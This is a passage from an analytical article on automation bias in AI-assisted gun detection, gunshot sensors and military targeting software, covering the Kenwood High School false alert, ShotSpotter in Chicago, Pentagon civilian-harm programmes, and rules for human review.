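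Call-takers can also leave out doubts that a caller expressed. In November 2014 a man in Cleveland reported someone on a swing pointing a gun at people, but said the gun was probably fake. The officers did not hear about his doubt, although relaying it would have taken the dispatcher about three more seconds. One of them shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. Gillooly (2020) argues that call-takers should preserve uncertainty when they assess a risk, so that officers neither overestimate nor underestimate it.

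### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

Software can now send the first report of a gun. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells a program that searches ordinary security camera footage for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County's public schools introduced it in 2023 and connected it to more than 7,000 cameras.

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old Black student, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and most other details from Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, an overview for Newsweek:

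- 7:04 pm. The software has flagged an object in Allen's hand, with a 90 percent probability of a firearm according to a later lawsuit. Omnilert's monitoring staff have looked at the images and passed the alert on. Fifteen people receive it, five in the school system and ten in the police department.
- 7:05 to 7:06. Two school safety managers and a police department official review the images, see no threat and cancel the alert.
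- 7:17. The school's principal, Kate Smith, has seen the alert but not the cancellation. She contacts the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- 7:23. The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the encounter as described in the students' lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the four boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

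The plaintiffs gave this account, but its main points are undisputed, and body-camera footage shows police confronting the group. Allen told The Baltimore Banner soon afterwards that he had put the empty bag in his pocket before the police came. So officers who expected a gun faced a boy with an object in his pocket, much as in Taylor's video. Allen raised his hands, but Taylor's experiment gives reason to worry about what might have happened if he had reached for the bag to show them.

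### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The Baltimore Banner describes the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Smith opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the student's hand. Zooming in on a phone could cause a user to miss the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text. She noticed it only after she had tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

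The procedure did not require her to act, because the school system sends alerts to principals only for their awareness and its central safety office decides whether to call the police. But someone who receives a picture of a possible gun at their own school will probably not treat it as merely informational. The inspector general could not verify that staff had received the training the schools described, because nobody produced attendance records.

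There were several human checks in this chain, and they produced different results:

| Who judged the alert | Decision | Was it automation bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Passed it on | Perhaps, but their job was to forward doubtful cases |
| Three school and police officials | Cancelled it | No, they rejected the machine's output within two minutes |
| The principal | Reported it to an officer | Partly, though she watched the video and tried to reach the safety staff |
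| The officers who responded | Treated it as a report of an armed person | No, they had a report from their own precinct |

The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but one person who had already received it did not learn of the cancellation. Her call led to a police response without going through the reviewers. A representative of the police department had helped cancel the alert, so the department had the information it needed to call off the response. In Kabul, too, the CIA's warning about children did not reach the drone's operators in time.

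The description of the evidence also changed before it reached the officers. The software had scored an object in a blurry image, but the officers heard that there was a suspicious person with a weapon. Nothing they heard indicated that the report came from a machine or that anyone had doubts. An officer who didn't know that software was involved could hardly judge how far to trust it.

Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it found a possible threat and sent it to people for review. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The inspector general thought the position and angle of his hand had triggered the alert. The company's argument is a fair defence of the detection software, since a screening program that never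 raised a false alarm would miss many guns. It is a less convincing defence of the whole product, because the messages were also part of the design and people could miss a cancellation while looking at the image they were supposed to examine.

The school system adopted the inspector general's recommendations and retrained its administrators. The inspector general also warned that schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

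The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software tracks moving objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts this. The reasoning is incomplete, because software can make more mistakes with dark-skinned hands even without information about race, if the contrast is poorer or the training images included too few such hands. Comparing false alerts by skin tone would show whether this happens, and the county has thousands of alerts to compare. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

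Four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) lists the defendants as the company, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The students want damages and a court order against such systems until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students" without protection against false alerts. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

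### How often gun alerts are right

According to the lawsuit, more than 99 percent of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false. The inspector general reported that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they forwarded to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police.

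These figures mean that out of 10,000 objects the software flagged, staff forwarded about 400, and fewer than four of those were a matter for the police. Some of the other alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were plain mistakes. But very few of the flagged objects were real threats, mainly because guns are so rare in schools.

This makes the alleged score of 90 percent misleading. If it meant a 90 percent chance of a real gun, nine out of ten alerts with that score would have shown one. Such high scores may be rare among the forwarded alerts, but the number more likely measures how closely an image resembles the guns the software was trained on. A principal who reads "90 percent" on a phone will naturally take it as the chance that a student is armed.

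TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different product, Wi-AI. Hempfield Area High School, which had agreed to help train the system, switched it off after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns.

The systems also miss guns. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fatally shot 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. Omnilert's software was running but gave no alert before the gunfire. The company says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026. In October 2026 a student brought a loaded gun into a high school in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and the district said its weapon detection system had not gone off (Escalante and White, 2026, *Kalamazoo Public Schools*).

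In these cases a lower alarm threshold might have caught the gun, but it would also have sent more false alerts to people like Smith. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. To weigh this benefit against the false alarms, one would need to know how many alerts the district received and how many of the six guns staff would have found anyway.

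### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood. An algorithm flags sounds that could be gunshots and calculates where they came from. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The employee is supposed to filter out fireworks, a known source of false alarms.

Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined every alert that sent police to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021:

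| Result | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Police went to the scene | 50,176 | 100% |
| Police recorded evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Police documented at least one stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Police recovered a gun in such a stop | 152 | 0.3% |

The figures cannot show how often the microphones detected real gunfire. The 91 percent of alerts with no recorded evidence of a gun crime may include real shots, because a shooter may leave before the police arrive and officers may not find the cartridge cases in the dark. The city also recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding these raises the share with evidence of a gun crime to 10.9 percent.

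Police orders in Chicago gave an automated gun alert the same priority as a gun crime in progress and warned officers that one or more offenders might still be there. In most cases, officers found nobody they had reason to stop. When an alert did lead to a stop, officers recovered no gun 86 percent of the time. Officers who expected to find a gunman at these scenes were therefore usually wrong, even if the original sound was a shot.

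The inspector general also found that the alerts influenced some officers even when none had sounded. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned the system but did not match any particular alert. In a sample of these, many officers referred to how often alerts sounded in the area. Past alerts, including false ones, could therefore make officers more suspicious of the people who live there.

ShotSpotter replied that the report did not reflect badly on its system, and that the police had consistently described the technology as important to their work. The inspector general's office had already said that if the police had better evidence, their record-keeping was obstructing the analysis, PBS reports. A better argument for the sensors comes from a study of Washington, DC, that the inspector general cites. Residents there called the emergency number in only about one in eight shooting incidents, so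 microphones can alert police to victims whom nobody reports.

Gunshot sensors also increase the number of armed responses. A study in St. Louis found that police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80 percent after the city installed them, without a significant reduction in crime. As with faster air campaigns, more responses mean more mistaken shootings unless the risk per response falls.

Two Chicago cases show the danger, since in both the officers answering an alert arrived expecting someone with a gun. In March 2021 an officer chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo and shot him dead less than a second after the boy had dropped a handgun and begun to raise his hands. The alert was correct, and prosecutors decided in 2022 not to charge the officer. In January 2024, according to the city's police oversight office, police shot at a boy who was setting off fireworks, and missed him. Officers might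 have fired at the sound of fireworks even without a sensor.

### How a street encounter differs from an air strike

An officer with a second to decide can't check a machine's advice, so the accuracy of the alert and the review before the encounter matter more than the officer's skill in questioning it. Suppose police answer 1,000 camera alerts, only five of which involve a real gun, and one in a hundred of the unarmed people, or about ten, pulls something from a pocket as suddenly as the man in Taylor's video. At Taylor's rates, officers told of a gun would shoot six of those ten people, and officers told nothing about an object would shoot three. If reviewers first cancelled all but 20 alerts and kept the five real ones, the expected number of wrong shootings would fall to about 0.1.

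Sudden movements like that are probably much rarer, and real officers may have more distance and cover, but the comparison still holds. In this example, better judgement by the officer could at most halve the number, while two minutes of review would almost eliminate it. The reviewers at Kenwood needed no more than two minutes. The calculation assumes that a cancellation reaches everyone who might call the police.

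Having several officers at a scene guards against mistakes less than it seems to. All eight officers at Kenwood were acting on the same report, so none of them could confirm it for the others. If one had fired, the others might have taken the shot as evidence that the boy was armed. A military strike cell, by contrast, can ask for another image or delay the strike if its target is not about to move.

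Police are better placed than pilots to discover a mistake before they fire. A family in a house that analysts have labelled a headquarters cannot show the pilot that they are civilians, whereas Allen could raise his hands and the officers could look in his pocket. Most false alerts therefore end without a death. But this protection depends on how a frightened person behaves. A teenager who runs, or does not hear the order, may seem to confirm the report, just as the airliner's silence seemed to confirm that it was hostile. The false alert could then also help to excuse the shooting in a US court.

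Police also find out whether an alert was right much sooner than an air force, which may have to visit a bomb site in enemy territory. Officers who search someone know within minutes whether there was a gun, though Chicago recorded no outcome for one alert in six. A police force could use these results to measure how often each system is right, in which places and for whom, and tell its officers before they arrive.

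## Rules, training and checks meant to prevent these errors

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian deaths that treated mistaken identity and biased judgement as problems in their own right. The Pentagon had put much of the plan in place by early 2025 but then abandoned most of it, without measuring whether it saved lives. Since the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command has relied more on software to catch bad intelligence. International rules add little protection, because those that name automation bias either are not binding or exempt armed forces.

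### The US plan of 2022

DoD OIG (2026), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, gives the fullest account of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. It drew on nine earlier studies of civilian harm, and Congress's audit agency found that it included 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations.

One objective was to reduce misidentification and cognitive bias, mainly through red teams. These designated critics, which the review of the Kabul strike had also proposed, were to challenge the identification of targets, sometimes as a fixed step in the targeting cycle. The Army reopened a school to train red teams and held its first course in autumn 2023. Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment.

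The table combines the inspector general's findings with staff numbers from The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which draws on an unreleased Pentagon report.

| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Red team school | Courses running | The Army stopped paying instructors |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises commands | 40 staff | 9 staff |
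| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 people | 1 person |
| Database of civilian harm | Three of five test versions finished | The Army stopped funding it |
| Steering committee of senior officials | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings after December 2024 |

The plan had problems before it was cut. The committee did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, and most offices struggled to hire qualified people. The inspector general describes the database as on track for use in October 2025, but also reports that testers found it unusable.

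The inspector general's summary rates seven of the 11 objectives as "mostly complete" in February 2025, though the appendix lists only six. The rating is generous, because an objective received it if just over half of its actions were mostly complete, and an action counted as mostly complete if just over half of the offices assigned to it were on track. An objective could therefore be rated "mostly complete" with little more than a quarter of its tasks on track.

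The plan called for the Joint Staff to standardise the words officers use to say how sure they are. The Joint Staff added common terms to its manuals, but these are only advice. An important gap remained because nobody defined how certain an officer must be to confirm a target's identity. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had called only for common wording. Even if the Joint Staff is right, a red team can hardly show that the evidence for a target falls short when no standard exists.

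### What stopped in 2025

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing or shrinking the center. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the policy behind it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but many offices had already acted as if he had approved the proposals. One command had largely given up its civilian harm staff by March 2025.

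US law still requires the Pentagon to run the center and to have a policy on civilian casualties. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, responded that the Pentagon complies because the center still has full-time staff. The inspector general's report concluded only that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security argues that the report shows violations of both that policy and federal law. The center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash".

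### Did the cuts cost lives?

Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that the cuts increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. Their warnings are informed judgments, not measurements, and some may come from people whose own programmes were losing money. Congress's auditors had recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects. The Pentagon refused, so there is no baseline for judging what happened next.

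Civilian deaths in Yemen are weak evidence that shrinking the programme led to more errors. In spring 2025, while the programme was being cut, a US campaign there reportedly killed at least 224 civilians in 52 days, about as many as US attacks had killed in the previous 23 years. But the bombing was also far more intense than before, which would have raised the toll anyway. The Pentagon has also accepted that two of the attacks killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If both counts are right, those two attacks caused well over half of the deaths, so the total is a poor measure of how often strikes went wrong.

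The link to Minab is plausible but unproven. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) lists safeguards that US forces had adopted in recent years, including using several intelligence sources and having teams advise on a target's civilian surroundings. A red team that asked who used the building might have found the school. But commanders had already disregarded automatic warnings about old intelligence, and they could have disregarded a red team too. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center.

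The cuts did more visible damage to the military's ability to count the dead. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces had used 13,629 munitions against Iran and that he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties. He also said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents by July. When Airwars tried to report deaths from the US attack on Venezuela, the responsible command had no procedure for receiving such reports, and the Pentagon referred it to the center's nine remaining staff. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of people killed or injured in 2025.

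The center has built a prototype AI assistant that analyses data on civilians near a target. In an Army exercise it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 percent, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. That could make up for some of the lost staff, but the published account includes nothing about the assistant's accuracy.

### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has changed how it checks targets, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The command, Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also use more public information, and staff follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets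 before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes are well suited to the failure at Minab, because public information would have revealed the school. But they leave at least two weaknesses. Maven cannot correct the official intelligence databases, so a person must still do that, and an uncorrected error could return in a later target list. Maven also now checks targets that it may have recommended itself, so the check is independent only to the extent that it uses different data.

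Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets and that commanders decide. A commander in a hurry may therefore still be free to override a flag. Central Command has published no figures on how many targets the new checks have flagged, how many of those flags were right or how many strikes they stopped.

### Six safeguards and the evidence for them

**A second reviewer** is meant to catch what the first one missed. Suppose a list contains 100 civilian buildings and the first reviewer catches 70. A second reviewer with equally good but separate information would catch 70 percent of the remaining 30, leaving 9. If both read the same mistaken file, the second might catch only a tenth of those 30, leaving 27. The evidence supports this distinction. In the follow-up to the 1999 flight experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as individuals, and several reviews of the Minab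 site confirmed the wrong label. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

Training in a system's limits should help people recognise when it fails. Such training has the best experimental support of the six measures, though the evidence is thin. Students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer false prompts from their computer, but they missed just as many events that it failed to flag. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but nobody has shown that training was the reason. In the US, the center's basic course reached only 212 people before the cuts, while more than 100,000 use Maven.

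Displays can show where information came from and how old it is. The New Arab describes alerts about old intelligence that did not stop the Minab strike, so showing the age of data is not enough if nobody has to act on it. Showing the source may help more, at least for senior officers, since Israeli commanders in Gaza could not see whether a person or an algorithm had proposed a target. But knowing the source might only make them approve fewer of the software's targets, without helping them tell valid targets from mistaken ones.

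Explanations are supposed to let a reviewer test the software's reasoning. An experiment with Israeli soldiers found that explanations made them more willing to approve the software's targets, but it did not measure whether they also rejected more of its mistakes.

A forced delay allows time for new information to arrive and for the reviewer to look for it. Two retired US generals illustrate its benefits and drawbacks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In Afghanistan in 2010, Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 above a convoy that came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he held back because he feared killing civilians. The enemy fire seemed to be doing little damage, so he could wait. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. David Deptula,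 who led air operations early in the same war, recalls that restrictive approval rules led the US to miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asks how many people died as a result.

Both stories are anecdotes, but they suggest that delay should depend on the target. Waiting a day to strike a naval base usually makes little difference because the base cannot move, but it usually means losing the chance to strike a man in a car.

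**Automatic checks** compare a proposed target with lists of protected sites. Palantir's version searches the area around the target in the military's global no-strike list and any other data sets the user selects. Users also decide how far from the target to search and how many checks to require. Such a check could prevent mistakes like the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which was on the no-strike list. A check against the list cannot protect a building that is missing from it, and the list can be out of date, so Palantir offers to add newer sources, such as phone locations and reports from aid groups.

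A check of this kind can also cause errors of omission if staff stop looking once it finds nothing. Suppose that 100 protected buildings are wrongly on a target list and that staff without the check would catch 50 of them. If the no-strike list includes 80 of the 100, at most 20 would be struck, even if staff caught none of the rest. If it includes only 40 and staff catch none of the rest, 60 would be struck, compared with 50 without the check. Relying on such software alone therefore reduces mistaken strikes only when its lists include a larger share of protected buildings than staff would catch themselves.

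### Rules that name automation bias

Three international texts address the problem by name, and none of them puts an enforceable duty on an army that uses targeting software.

| Text | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) | Training for people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias | Nobody, since states endorse it voluntarily |
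| Draft text on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Measures by states to reduce automation bias among operators | Nobody so far, since states have not adopted it |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Design that lets human overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system | Providers of "high-risk" systems, but not of systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

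The United States launched the Political Declaration, which covers both software that advises people and weapons that act alone. Under the declaration, states "should" train their personnel. A government that endorses it and then stops training them may face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments in UN talks agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Russia has resisted a binding text, and the United States had proposed a non-binding agreement.

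Even a binding treaty might not cover systems like Maven or Lavender, because the talks concern autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun see three options for software that only advises: states could add it to these talks, open separate ones or take no specific approach. They recommend that states consider a separate process, but say the choice depends on what states are willing to support. Adding advisory software to the current talks would use an existing forum, but could slow a negotiation that has already taken 13 years.

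The AI Act is the only one of the three with legal force, and it requires more than awareness of automation bias. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

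The EU AI Act's military exemption depends on how a system is used. A program that an army uses only for targeting is exempt, but the Act would apply if a police force in the EU used the same program for a high-risk purpose. The Act therefore requires more protection against automation bias when European police use software to identify a suspect than when a European army uses it to choose whom to bomb. Armed forces are still bound by the law of war, which requires feasible precautions but does not mention automation bias.

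### When human review is only a formality

All of these rules, and most armies' statements, rely on a person to approve the machine's output. Critics say this person can become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets said he had "zero added-value as a human", beyond a stamp of approval. Such a review protects nobody and may do harm, because commanders can say that a human decided and leave the reviewer to take the blame.

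Reviewers are likely to rush their checks when software produces targets faster than they can examine them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that took over Project Maven, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If a careful check takes five minutes, keeping up would require about 83 reviewers working without breaks. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armies mainly deploy these systems "to maximize operational efficiency". An army with that aim has little reason to pay for that many reviewers.

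Defenders of human review reply that it works when the reviewer has enough time, separate information and the authority to refuse. Most of the reviews that failed lacked at least one of these. The commanders at Minab left no time to recheck old records. The strike cell in Kabul did not know it was watching an aid office. In Mosul in 2016, a participant in a review meeting doubted that the children near a target were only passing through, but had no power to stop the strike. By contrast, the officials who reviewed the false gun alert at Kenwood High School could see the images themselves and were allowed to cancel the alert, which they did within two minutes.

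This reply is convincing as a diagnosis, but nobody has tested it by giving one targeting cell all three conditions and another none. It also shows why Human Rights Watch's demand that targeting decisions not rest "solely" on AI recommendations is too weak by itself. An army can meet that demand by having someone spend 20 seconds reviewing the same file the software used. A stronger rule would set a minimum review time for each kind of target, require evidence from a source the software did not use, and let the reviewer block a strike until a more senior officer takes responsibility for it in writing.

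The practical objection is that an army drops these conditions when it most needs them. Deptula argues that checks built for Afghanistan would be of little use in a war with China, where US forces might attack thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects few civilians around the most valuable targets, such as buried command posts. That may be true of command posts, but the base at Minab was an ordinary military target with a school next door. A force that cannot check every target could still reserve full review for buildings in or near towns.

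### Records of what the software did

Nobody can tell whether these safeguards work without knowing which strikes involved AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine-learning software had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

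When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. If the records don't show where the military used AI, an investigation cannot rule it out, and the lack of any indication is weak evidence that AI wasn't used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

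Better records of AI's role in strikes look feasible. Whitworth has said that his agency uses AI so routinely that it created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. Staff could copy that label into the file on each strike. Shabibi reports that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria is classified, which suggests that the military may hold at least some of this information and has chosen not to release it.

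To compare error rates, researchers would need to know how many strikes used AI, how many did not, and how many in each group hit the wrong target. They would also need about 430 investigated strikes of each kind, five times as many as the US carried out that night, to tell an error rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent.

Recording only whether AI was used in a strike would no longer be enough. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, which leaves hardly any strikes without AI for comparison. For each strike, the record would have to show whether the software proposed the target, moved an existing target up the list, estimated the civilian harm or only displayed a map. Researchers could then compare targets proposed by the software with those proposed by people. According to the same commentary, no US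 rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after a strike that gravely harms civilians, so even complete records might stay inside the force that made the mistake.
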